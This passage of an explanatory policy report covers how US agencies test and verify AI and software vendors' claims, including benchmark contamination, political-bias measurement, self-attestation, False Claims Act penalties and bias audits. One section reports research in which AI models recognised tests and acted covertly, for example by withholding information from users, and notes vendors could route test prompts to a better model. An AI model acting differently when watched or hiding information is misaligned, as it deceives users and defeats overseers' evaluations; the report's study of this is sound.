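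Like the Energy Department's "reasonably designed processes", "reasonable efforts" describe the vendor's conduct, so a bad score on a government test would not by itself prove a breach. After requiring reasonable efforts, the sentence continues "and must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete. A strict reader could take this second "must" as an unqualified duty, although GSA probably intended "reasonable efforts" to qualify the whole sentence.

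An agency can stop using a model without proving a breach, because the final clause lets the government suspend use "at any time". The June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the problem. If the government ends the contract for cause, the vendor may owe the costs of removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. The March draft set no limit, and the June draft left it blank for the contracting officer to fill in. For most agencies, then, a test will matter mainly as evidence when they decide whether to keep using the model.

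### Should the questions be secret?

Under the March draft, the government did not have to disclose its test questions or methods. The June draft required disclosure only if officials cited bias as the reason for acting against a vendor. The Business Software Alliance argued that companies could not build products to meet a standard they were not allowed to see, and that agencies would create inconsistent tests. It asked for public, widely accepted benchmarks, with advance notice and a limit on how often the government could run them.

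The objection to inconsistent tests is strong, since agencies once gave accessibility vendors contradictory instructions this way. Also, if a test is secret and an official writes loaded questions or marks a correct answer as biased, nobody outside the agency can discover the mistake.

The case for keeping tests secret is that a vendor can train its model on a known test, either deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain the questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, checked for this by writing new problems that matched the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a widely used public benchmark. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Models that were better at reproducing the old questions from memory tended to lose more accuracy, as one would expect if they had seen those questions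 in training. The leading models of the time showed little sign of the problem, so a leak does not always inflate a score by much. A buyer usually cannot tell whether a leak has inflated a score, because developers seldom disclose the overlap between their training data and their tests.

An agency can tell vendors what it expects without showing them the exact test questions. It could publish the subjects, the scoring rule, the pass mark and a few dozen sample questions, and keep the other questions secret. After each round, it could release the questions it had used and write new ones. Vendors could then challenge a bad question, but they could not have trained on it before the test.

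Even secret questions pass through the vendor's computers, because officials are testing a live service. GSA anticipated this in March by classing the government's benchmarks and test data as "Government Data", which contractors may not use to train models, and by restricting human access to it. The agency would find it hard to check whether a vendor had kept to these terms inside its own systems, so fresh questions give better protection.

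### What a clean test proves

Suppose an agency sends 1,000 independent prompts to a model and finds no bad answers. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The agency can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the "rule of three" to estimate this upper limit as roughly 3 divided by *n* after *n* trials without a failure.

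At a million queries a month, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 bad answers. To lower the limit to 100 a month, the agency would need about 30,000 prompts without a failure. The limit holds only if the grader recognises every bad answer. If the grader misses one failure in five, the limit after 1,000 apparently clean answers rises from 0.3% to about 0.37%.

The calculation holds only if the test prompts resemble real use. Imagine that 1% of an agency's queries concern elections and that the model answers a fifth of these badly. At a million queries a month, it will give 2,000 bad answers. The result of a 1,000-prompt test depends on how officials choose the prompts:

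- If no prompt mentions elections, the model passes with no failures.
- If the prompts are a random sample of real queries, about ten will concern elections, and the model still has a 13% chance of passing without a failure.
- If every prompt concerns elections, officials will see about 200 failures.

A random sample is the right way to estimate how often the model fails overall. A targeted test is much better at finding a particular weakness, but its failure rate does not apply to ordinary use. An agency that has money for only one test must choose between estimating the overall failure rate and looking for a particular weakness.

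Officials can confirm some vendor claims by testing. Suppose a vendor promises that its model wrongly refuses fewer than one in 100 harmless requests. If officials send 1,000 representative requests and count four wrongful refusals or fewer, they can be 95% confident that the promise is true. But a test of this size can be unfair to the vendor. A model that wrongly refuses one request in 200, half the promised limit, would fail more than half of such tests. With 5,000 requests, it would almost always pass. Officials can't do this calculation for a claim that a model is "unbiased" or "safe" unless the vendor gives a number.

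Officials also have to decide how many times to ask each question. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that at least one model had got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly, missing between 11 and 22 questions. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question, the average for those five fell to 86%, leaving an average of about 76 questions that each model could not answer reliably.

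Occasional random errors can produce a gap of this size. A model with a 97% chance of being right on any one try would give five correct answers in a row only 86% of the time. The single-try score is still the better guide to the total of bad answers in a month. Consistency matters more where an agency must treat people alike, because two applicants who ask a benefits chatbot the same question should get the same answer. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, so the gap may be different in an office that uses only text.

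In some ways these tests are stronger evidence than an accessibility scan, which covers only the faults its rules can detect. An agency can write prompts about any subject it cares about, and a person or another model can judge what the answers mean. If the prompts are a random sample of real queries, the agency can also quantify the risk that remains after a clean result, which it cannot do after a clean scan. The scan has the advantages of a settled list of requirements and repeatable results.

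### Measuring political bias

Political bias is harder to test than wrongful refusal, because people disagree about what an unbiased answer looks like. One common method uses paired prompts. A tester asks the model to write a short argument for raising the minimum wage, then asks for an argument against it in otherwise identical words. If the first reply is three confident paragraphs and the second begins with a warning and ends after four lines, the model has treated the two sides differently. The tester repeats this with many topics and reports the proportion of pairs in which the model treated both sides even-handedly.

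Anthropic published a method of this kind in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It used 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as essays and humour. A language model graded each pair for even-handedness and checked whether the replies acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model refused to help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%.

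The grader in those tests was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under examination. Anthropic checked how much this mattered by having other models grade the same kind of material. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual judgements of even-handedness, while human graders agreed with each other on only 85% in a similar exercise. However, graders can agree with one another and still share a bias. The 8% disagreement between the two models is also larger than the 5% on which Opus 4.1 fell short. A buyer could reasonably conclude that Llama 4 was less even-handed than the others, but a difference of a point or two is too small to justify choosing between the top four.

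OpenAI measured something different in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of the question on each topic, from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. Its grading model looked for five faults:

- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side of a disputed question
- escalating the user's emotional language
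- dismissing the user's point of view
- refusing a political question without good reason

OpenAI found that its models stayed close to objective on neutral questions and did worse on emotionally charged ones, especially those with a strong liberal slant. An agency could therefore raise or lower a model's score just by changing the proportion of charged questions in the test.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, computer code and other nonpolitical subjects, and OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted queries. If only 1% of responses touched on politics, for example, a rate of 0.01% overall would mean that 1% of the political ones were biased. The rate for political questions is more relevant to an agency whose staff write mainly about public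 policy.

In independent research, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) also found effects of wording. Models' answers to a popular political questionnaire changed when they no longer had to choose from a list of options, and changed again with small differences in phrasing. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) aimed for more realistic prompts. It combined about 3,900 templates from real requests for writing help with 212 political issues, each in a neutral, a favourable and a critical version, to make 2.49 million prompts. All ten models tested showed persistent leanings on some issues, and the leanings were very similar across models. On a subset of the issues, every model was closer to the opinions of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters.

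*Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) reports 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans about the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. People generally saw the answers as leaning left, and Democrats often agreed with Republicans about this. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted. Because a short instruction can change the result, an agency has good reason to test the system with the agency's own instructions in place, as GSA's clause allows.

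These methods measure even-handedness, the presence of listed faults, and public perception. A model could do well on one and badly on another. Even-handedness can also conflict with accuracy. If a tester asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and then for evidence that they don't, an accurate model should not give two equally persuasive replies. An agency needs to leave such pairs out of a neutrality test, so someone has to decide which disputes are political and which are factual.

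These studies can't show how biased a model sold in late 2026 is, because developers have since replaced the versions the studies tested. An agency can still reuse the methods. It could announce in advance which definition of bias it would apply, grade the replies with models from two developers, and have people examine every pair on which the graders disagreed. A vendor could then contest particular verdicts.

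### Selective scores and models that recognise tests

A vendor can report a true score and still mislead a buyer by leaving out its other scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A few large developers could test several versions privately and publish only the result they preferred. The researchers counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

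Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 versions can each answer 80% of a certain kind of question, and the developer tests each on a different random sample of 1,000. By chance, the best will score about 82.5%. A developer that published only this result could honestly describe it as the score its model achieved, but a fresh test of the same model would probably give about 80%.

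When the government runs the tests, officials see every result, so the vendor can't choose which ones to show them. But an official who wanted to keep a favoured vendor, or drop an unpopular one, could run several secret tests and cite the most convenient result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warned Will that the final wording still leaves some room for officials to put political pressure on a vendor. An agency can reduce this risk by recording its questions, its pass mark and the number of runs before it starts testing.

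A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

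*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's ability to recognise a test can affect its behaviour. The researchers placed OpenAI models in situations that gave them a reason to act covertly, for example by withholding relevant information from a user. The models' written reasoning often included statements that they were probably in a test. Covert behaviour became less common when the researchers altered the reasoning to suggest a test more strongly, and more common when they removed such statements. Special training had cut one model's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, but the researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising tests more often.

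Neither study measured whether models give more balanced political answers when they recognise a test, so the size of this effect on a government bias test is unknown. The bias tests would be easy to spot, however, because few real users ask for hundreds of matched arguments about abortion and taxation in one afternoon. The vendor could spot them too, particularly if officials use a testing interface that the vendor built, and could send those prompts to a better model or one with stricter instructions. Officials can make detection harder by using ordinary accounts, spreading the prompts over several weeks and copying the style of real queries, including typing errors.

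An agency can grade answers that the model has already given to its staff, which almost entirely avoids the problem of the model detecting a test. A random sample of past queries also meets the condition that the prompts resemble real use. This method is slower, because someone must establish the right answer to each question, and the agency has to protect any personal information in the records. It is also a poor way to measure political bias, since few officials ask for both sides of the same argument.

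## Security self-attestations and penalties for false ones

An agency cannot find out by questioning a chatbot who can alter the vendor's code or whether the vendor's programmers log in with more than a password. Checking these things requires an inspection inside the company. Federal buyers have mostly accepted a signed statement instead, backed by the threat of penalties if it proves false. They have done this on a large scale for two kinds of security claim, and the government loosened its requirements for both in 2026.

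### The software form

In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update to network software from SolarWinds, whose customers included many federal agencies. President Biden issued an executive order on cybersecurity in May 2021, and in September 2022 OMB told agencies to use software only if its producer had attested to secure development practices. OMB and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency released a common attestation form in March 2024, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). Early drafts required the chief executive or chief operating officer to sign. The final version also accepted a designee, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*.

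In GSA's edition of the form, *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024), the officer attests that, "to the best of my knowledge", the company "presently makes consistent use" of a list of practices. An inspector with full access to the company could check some of these practices much more easily than others.

| Practice on the form | What an inspector could establish |
|---|---|
| Enforcing multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password, where the company builds software | Whether anyone can log in with a password alone |
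| Running a programme through which outsiders can report security flaws | Whether the programme exists and how quickly staff respond |
| Making "a good-faith effort" to maintain trusted sources of code | Whether the company made some effort |
| Recording where code came from "to the greatest extent feasible" | Which records exist, but not whether more were feasible |
| Encrypting sensitive data "to the extent practicable and based on risk" | Which data the company encrypts, but not whether it should encrypt more |

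The form required no evidence for any of these claims. A producer could attach an assessment by an approved outside firm instead of having someone at the company sign, but signing was far cheaper. GSA's form gives a completion time of 3 hours and 20 minutes, including gathering the data. One signature could cover everything a company made. It also bound the company for future versions of the software until it told its customers that its practices had changed, a rule that accessibility reports don't have.

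A company that could not attest to a practice could say so, describe how it was limiting the risk and submit a plan for improvement. The agency then had to ask OMB for an extension or waiver to keep using the software, so, as with accessibility reports, a vendor that admitted a gap made more work for its customer than one that signed.

OMB withdrew the mandate on January 23, 2026, in memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. In it, OMB director Russell Vought (2026) called the old procedures "unproven and burdensome" and argued that they had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also objected that they kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their own risks and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form, and may write contracts that entitle them to a list of a product's components. According to Crowell &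 Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), the administration had dropped a plan to write the form into the purchasing regulation before the withdrawal.

Vought gives no measurements of the form's costs or benefits. "Unproven" seems fair, because agencies that collected signatures without evidence had little way to learn whether companies followed the practices. "Burdensome" is more doubtful. Lipner, who directs the industry group SAFECode, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group did not find the attestation especially burdensome, since any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements. SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered too few of the practices in the federal framework. The burden would have been heavier for companies without such a programme, but the form was meant to change those companies'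 practices.

### Contractors that score themselves

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, spent several years moving from self-assessment towards outside checks. About 200,000 companies supply it, and many hold information that is sensitive but not classified. Since 2016, contractors with such information have had to meet 110 security requirements from SP 800-171, a National Institute of Standards and Technology publication, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). A contractor scores itself by starting at 110 and subtracting points for each unmet requirement. Some requirements are worth several points, so scores can fall as low as −203.

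In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements. The next year the department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme to check compliance, and it later simplified the programme after contractors complained about its cost and complexity. The revised programme has three levels. At Level 1, companies with less sensitive information assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements, and every three years an accredited outside firm must examine most companies that hold defence-related information. At Level 3, the Pentagon's own assessors check 24 additional requirements.

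The Pentagon's assessors have found at least one self-assigned score that was far too high. LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, reported a perfect 110 in October 2021. In February 2024, an official assessment gave it −170, according to Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026). LOGZONE had lost 280 of the 313 points that a company can lose. The case shows how large an error can be, but GAO does not say how often scores are overstated.

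The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit body that accredits the outside assessors, calls self-assessment "a failed methodology". It says the Pentagon has evidence of this but gives no figures, and it has an obvious interest in outside assessment. Its account of its own experience is more persuasive because it is less flattering. It had to meet the same 110 requirements, and it concedes that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and the official one that followed. It also points out that a company's technical staff have a conflict of interest, since any fault they report to their managers may look like their own failure.

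### The suspension of outside certification

Self-assessment requirements took effect on November 10, 2025, and outside certification was due to start a year later. On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended outside certification and the two phases after it, listed in McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), which carried out the suspension, permits self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2 and tells contracting officers to remove the suspended requirements from solicitations and existing contracts. Contractors must still protect the information, and according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, the Pentagon suspended only "one specific mechanism for verifying" that they do.

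Cost was the main argument for the suspension. GAO reports official estimates of $4,042 to $117,768 per assessment, depending on the type, and about three-quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers are small businesses. LOGZONE received about $682,000 from the Navy under two contracts over nearly four years, and one assessment at the top of the range would have cost 17% of that. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said the programme was hitting small and medium-sized businesses "inappropriately hard" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). More than half of those who answered the department's request for comments supported the pause, although companies that dislike a rule are more likely to comment on it. Universities with defence contracts asked for more flexible requirements (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

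The Cyber AB replies that the largest expense is meeting the 110 requirements, which remain in force, rather than paying an assessor to confirm compliance. This argument is strong, because a contractor that had truly earned its score of 110 faced only the assessor's fee and some preparation. If a company had to spend heavily on security to get certified, its earlier score was probably too high. The Cyber AB adds that about 80% of the assessment firms are small businesses that had to meet the same standard. But those firms sell security expertise, so a machine shop may find the work much harder.

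The second argument was about whether there were enough assessors. By December 2025 the Cyber AB had authorized 92 assessment firms, and there were 633 certified assessors. GAO criticized the Pentagon for not documenting how it would cope if the private sector could not supply enough assessors, and warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme. In May 2026, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported experts' view that the Pentagon needed thousands of assessors, not just around 100.

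The Cyber AB counted more than 110 firms and 1,100 certified assessors by August and expected to have enough by the end of 2028. A rough calculation suggests that this would have been difficult but not hopeless. Each assessment requires at least three assessors, so 1,100 people can form about 366 teams. If each team finished one assessment a month, they could certify about 13,000 companies in the three years before the first certificates expired. If one in ten of the Pentagon's suppliers needed a certificate, the demand would be 20,000. The monthly pace and the one-in-ten share are invented, but the calculation shows how much capacity depends on team size. The Cyber AB has proposed a minimum of two assessors, which would raise the total to almost 20,000. It also wants to replace the government background checks, which take months for each new assessor.

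Davies's other objection was that certification is a "point-in-time" check, while security changes daily. This also applies to self-assessment, which Level 2 companies likewise repeat only every three years, with a yearly affirmation in between. The Cyber AB would let assessors monitor companies continuously and re-examine only the parts of a network that had changed. Under the current rules, a company that makes a significant change must pay for a full new assessment, which discourages it from improving its security.

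By late October, the Pentagon's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). During the pause, the department is relying on self-assessments and a limited number of official checks, so it depends mainly on contractors' fear of getting caught to prevent false scores.

### How the False Claims Act works

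The False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, allows the United States to recover money from people who cheat it. In a typical case against a contractor, the government has to prove three things:

- Falsity: the contractor's request for payment, or a statement supporting it, was untrue or misleading.
- Knowledge: the contractor knew this, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. An honest mistake is not enough, but the government need not prove that anyone intended to defraud it.
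- Materiality: the falsehood had a natural tendency to influence the decision to pay, or was capable of influencing it.

A contractor found liable owes three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim. SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny* explains that a contractor may be liable even if no hacker exploited the weakness. Private people can also sue on the government's behalf and usually receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. An employee who knows a score is false therefore has a strong reason to report it.

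Materiality is often the hardest of the three to prove. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a case about a clinic that billed a public insurance programme for treatment by unqualified staff, the Supreme Court called the standard "demanding". Officials cannot make a requirement material just by labelling it a condition of payment, although the label counts as evidence. If they know that a contractor is violating a requirement and keep paying in full, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material, which makes the violation harder to punish later.

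LOGZONE might have used this argument. Its alleged false claims ran until March 2025, 13 months after the Pentagon's assessors had recorded the score of −170. The government could have answered that the Navy officials who approved the bills did not know about the assessment. No court decided the question, because the company settled in June 2026 for $507,144. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* says the claims are "allegations only". Half of the sum was restitution, so LOGZONE paid double the agreed loss. Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that companies that settle normally pay less than the triple damages they would risk at trial. For LOGZONE, triple damages would have been about $761,000 before penalties.

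An official check exposed LOGZONE, but a whistleblower started a larger case. In May 2025, a defence contractor and the company that had acquired its cybersecurity business agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that they had not met the Pentagon's security requirements, according to Mayer Brown (2026). A whistleblower's share of 15% to 30% would be $1.26 million to $2.52 million. The acquiring company had to answer for its predecessor's conduct, so a company buying a contractor has its own reason to verify the contractor's attestations. The Justice Department has continued to bring such cases during the CMMC suspension. Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act Risk* reports that Honeywell Aerospace agreed in September 2026 to pay $2,042,518 over the alleged failings of one business unit.

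### A blind camper's lawsuit

False claims laws can also apply to false promises about accessibility. Bryan Bashin, a blind camping enthusiast, sued Conduent State & Local Solutions and its subcontractor US eDirect under California's False Claims Act. The companies had built ReserveCalifornia.com, the website for booking campsites, cabins and tours in the state's parks. Bashin's *Second Amended Complaint* alleges that they promised the parks department a website that would comply with state and federal accessibility requirements, but that blind visitors had been unable to use the site since its launch on August 1, 2017.

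Bashin sued in 2018. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, but in 2019 it let the claims about their statements in the bidding process go ahead, according to Perkins Coie's *Web Accessibility Suit Alleging False Claims Act Violations Survives in California Court* (2019). Bashin alleged that the companies had wrongly claimed tens of millions of dollars over a six-year contract. The parties settled, and a judge gave final approval on November 8, 2023. Relman Colfax, one of the law firms that represented Bashin, values the settlement at more than $2 million. LexBlog reports that, as far as his lawyers knew, no disability rights plaintiff had used a state False Claims Act this way before.

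State law and the contract required the website to conform to WCAG, so Bashin's lawyers could compare it with published criteria, as the librarians did with their databases. Bashin also didn't need a source inside the companies, because he discovered the problem when he tried to book a campsite. A user of a defence contractor's services would probably never notice that its staff lacked multi-factor authentication, so security cases depend more on auditors and employees.

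The lawsuit came too late to help many blind campers. More than six years passed between the site's launch and the approval of the settlement, and during that time sighted visitors were booking the most popular places. A penalty can repay the state, but it can't undo harms such as a missed summer holiday or the theft of a weapon design.

### When lying pays

Punishing false claims can still partly replace checking them in advance, if vendors expect to be punished. Suppose a vendor can win a $5 million contract with a false claim and make a $1 million profit on the contract. If someone exposes the lie and a court treats the whole $5 million as the government's loss, triple damages come to $15 million. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the vendor gains $1 million either way and expects to pay *p* × $15 million, so lying is profitable only if *p* is below 1/15, or about 7%.

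The government can reach that level without inspecting every contractor. If it examined one contractor in 40 each year, chosen at random, a vendor with a three-year contract would have a 7.3% chance of being inspected. Certifying every contractor once in three years would take more than 13 times as many assessments. Whistleblowers would raise the chance of exposure at little cost to the government. This is the best argument for combining self-assessment with occasional official checks, which is roughly what the Pentagon is doing during the suspension. How well it works depends on how many checks the Pentagon carries out and how it chooses the companies.

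The example assumes that exposure always leads to the full penalty. In practice, the government may fail to prove that the statement was false, that the vendor knew, or that the falsehood was material. If it succeeds half the time, the expected penalty falls by half and the break-even chance of exposure doubles.

| Chance that an exposed vendor has to pay $15 million | Lying pays if the chance of exposure is below |
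|---|---|
| 100% | 7% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 5% | Lying pays even if exposure is certain |

Vague wording makes a false attestation harder to prove. A court can decide whether a company required a second proof of identity on a given date, but it would struggle to decide whether the company had recorded the origin of its code "to the greatest extent feasible", because two honest experts could disagree. If the attestation is made "to the best of my knowledge", a lawyer also has to establish what the person who signed the software form knew. Honest vendors want such phrases to protect them from liability for small lapses, but the phrases protect dishonest vendors just as well.

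Settlements weaken the deterrent as well. LOGZONE paid $507,144, less than the $682,000 it received from the two contracts. Suppose, for illustration, that a company in its position made a 10% profit on that revenue and saved $100,000 by neglecting security. It would have gained about $168,000, and the same penalty would deter it only if the chance of exposure were above 33%. Legal fees and lost business would lower that threshold. A small company may also be unable to pay a large penalty. If a vendor with the $1 million gain would go bankrupt after paying $2 million, the other $13 million does not deter it, and lying is profitable on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. Penalties are therefore likely to have the least effect on the small businesses that find certification hardest to afford.

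The calculation also assumes that every vendor who makes a false statement does so knowingly, after weighing the risk of being caught. Many of the errors that librarians found in accessibility reports looked more like misunderstandings or neglect, and a vendor that sincerely believes its report will not weigh that risk. Under the law's standard of reckless disregard, however, a company that signs without looking into the facts may still be liable. This gives vendors that know the law a reason to test their products before filling in the form.

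### Definite statements about AI

Penalties could be especially useful for claims in AI documents that a buyer cannot check from outside, because the developer's employees may know whether those claims are true. An employee could bring a case over a definite falsehood, but would have almost nothing to report about a vague phrase such as "diverse datasets".

The vague promises below are typical of AI documents and contracts, and the definite statements are invented.

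| Vague promise | Definite statement | Records that could prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| We use reasonable efforts to keep the model neutral | On March 1 we ran the attached 1,000 pairs of prompts on version 2.3, and two graders judged 94% of the pairs even-handed | The replies and the graders' scores |
| We monitor the model for harmful changes | We have rerun the attached safety test within two days of every update since June | The dates of the updates and tests |
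| Human review is mandatory | An employee read every rejection before we sent it to the applicant | The times at which staff opened and approved each case |

The definite statements in the table describe what the vendor did and measured, which it knows when it signs. They don't guarantee what a language model will write. A statement that a model scored 94% for neutrality on March 1 remains true even if the model gives a slanted answer on March 2. A claim to have made "reasonable efforts", the standard in GSA's final clause, is much harder to disprove, though a vendor that made no effort would still be in breach.

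OMB's instruction to label its AI requirements as material should help the government in court, but after *Escobar* the label is not conclusive. How agencies act on the documents will count for more. If an agency learns that a vendor never ran the bias tests it reported and keeps paying anyway, the vendor can argue that the tests were not material. Agencies can strengthen their position by recording which statements they relied on when they chose the product, and by objecting promptly when one turns out to be false.

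Low prices also make damages a weak deterrent. If the government's loss were only the 42 cents that each agency pays xAI for Grok, triple damages would come to $1.26 per agency. The penalty for each false claim, now more than $14,000, would still apply, but that is trivial for a large AI company. The government can also bar a dishonest contractor from future work, which is a greater threat because it could cost the company far more than it earned from a cheap introductory contract.

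## Outside auditors, inspectors and mathematical proof

A false claims case usually starts after the government has bought the product. An agency that wants evidence sooner but cannot inspect the vendor's company has to depend on someone who can, such as an auditor or a public inspector. For a few kinds of claim, the vendor can instead supply a mathematical proof that anyone can check.

### New York's audits of hiring software

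In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144 covers software that scores or recommends people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, the results are public, and candidates have received notice. As with Section 508, the duty falls on the organization that uses the software, not the company that sells it.

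The required test compares selection rates. Suppose a tool recommends 200 of 500 men (40%) and 150 of 500 women (30%). The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. The ordinance sets no pass mark and does not require an employer that finds a disparity to do anything, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out. Other discrimination laws still apply.

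An auditor may examine other features of the tool but does not have to. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also do not specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision, how the auditor gains access to the algorithm, or what evidence to collect. A good ratio therefore proves very little about the product, and even software that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1.

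Even the ratio may not describe the employer that publishes it, because the city's rules let employers rely, under certain conditions, on an audit that pools several employers' records. Suppose a tool recommends 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women at a large employer, but 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women at a small one. The pooled ratio is 0.95, although the small employer's is 0.50. More ordinary data problems are also common. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe building software for their audit firm to run the required tests, and they list data reliability and the choice of demographic groups among the difficulties.

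For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 (4.6%) and the required notices to applicants from only 13 (3.3%). Some of the others were presumably breaking the law, but outsiders could not tell which, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have concluded that the law does not cover its tool, or may have ignored the law.

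Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered all the public audits they could find up to early November 2024 and, with great difficulty, found 116. These are unlikely to be a fair sample of the tools in use, because an employer with an embarrassing ratio has a reason to decide that the law does not apply to it. Penalties start at only $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

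New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The department has agreed to adopt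 most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

The word "potential" matters because the Comptroller does not decide who broke the law. But two public bodies did the same kind of check and got results of 1 and 17, so at least one of them checked badly. A law that requires audits also needs a competent enforcer to identify those who have not had one.

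### Six AI companies promise auditors

Local Law 144 concerns particular uses of software, but the developers of the largest AI models have now promised audits of the models themselves. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to set up an internal safety team and bring in an outside auditor by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They must also announce by December 31 how they will introduce internal controls, and have minimum standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. They will "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by that January date.

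The accord that the companies signed with the administration in September contained no dates, so the deadlines are a real addition. However, Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31.

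The promised controls are meant to monitor alignment and "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such controls matter a good deal to an agency that gives a model access to its network, but they would not help an agency decide whether a chatbot gives accurate answers about housing benefits or treats two political parties alike. Buyers will need to read the scope of each audit before relying on it.

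### Who pays the auditor

A company that hires its own auditor can also replace it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the fullest recent proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models, argues that making the fee independent of the result is not enough, because the auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. AI evaluators also depend on the developer for access to its next model, which gives them another reason to be tactful.

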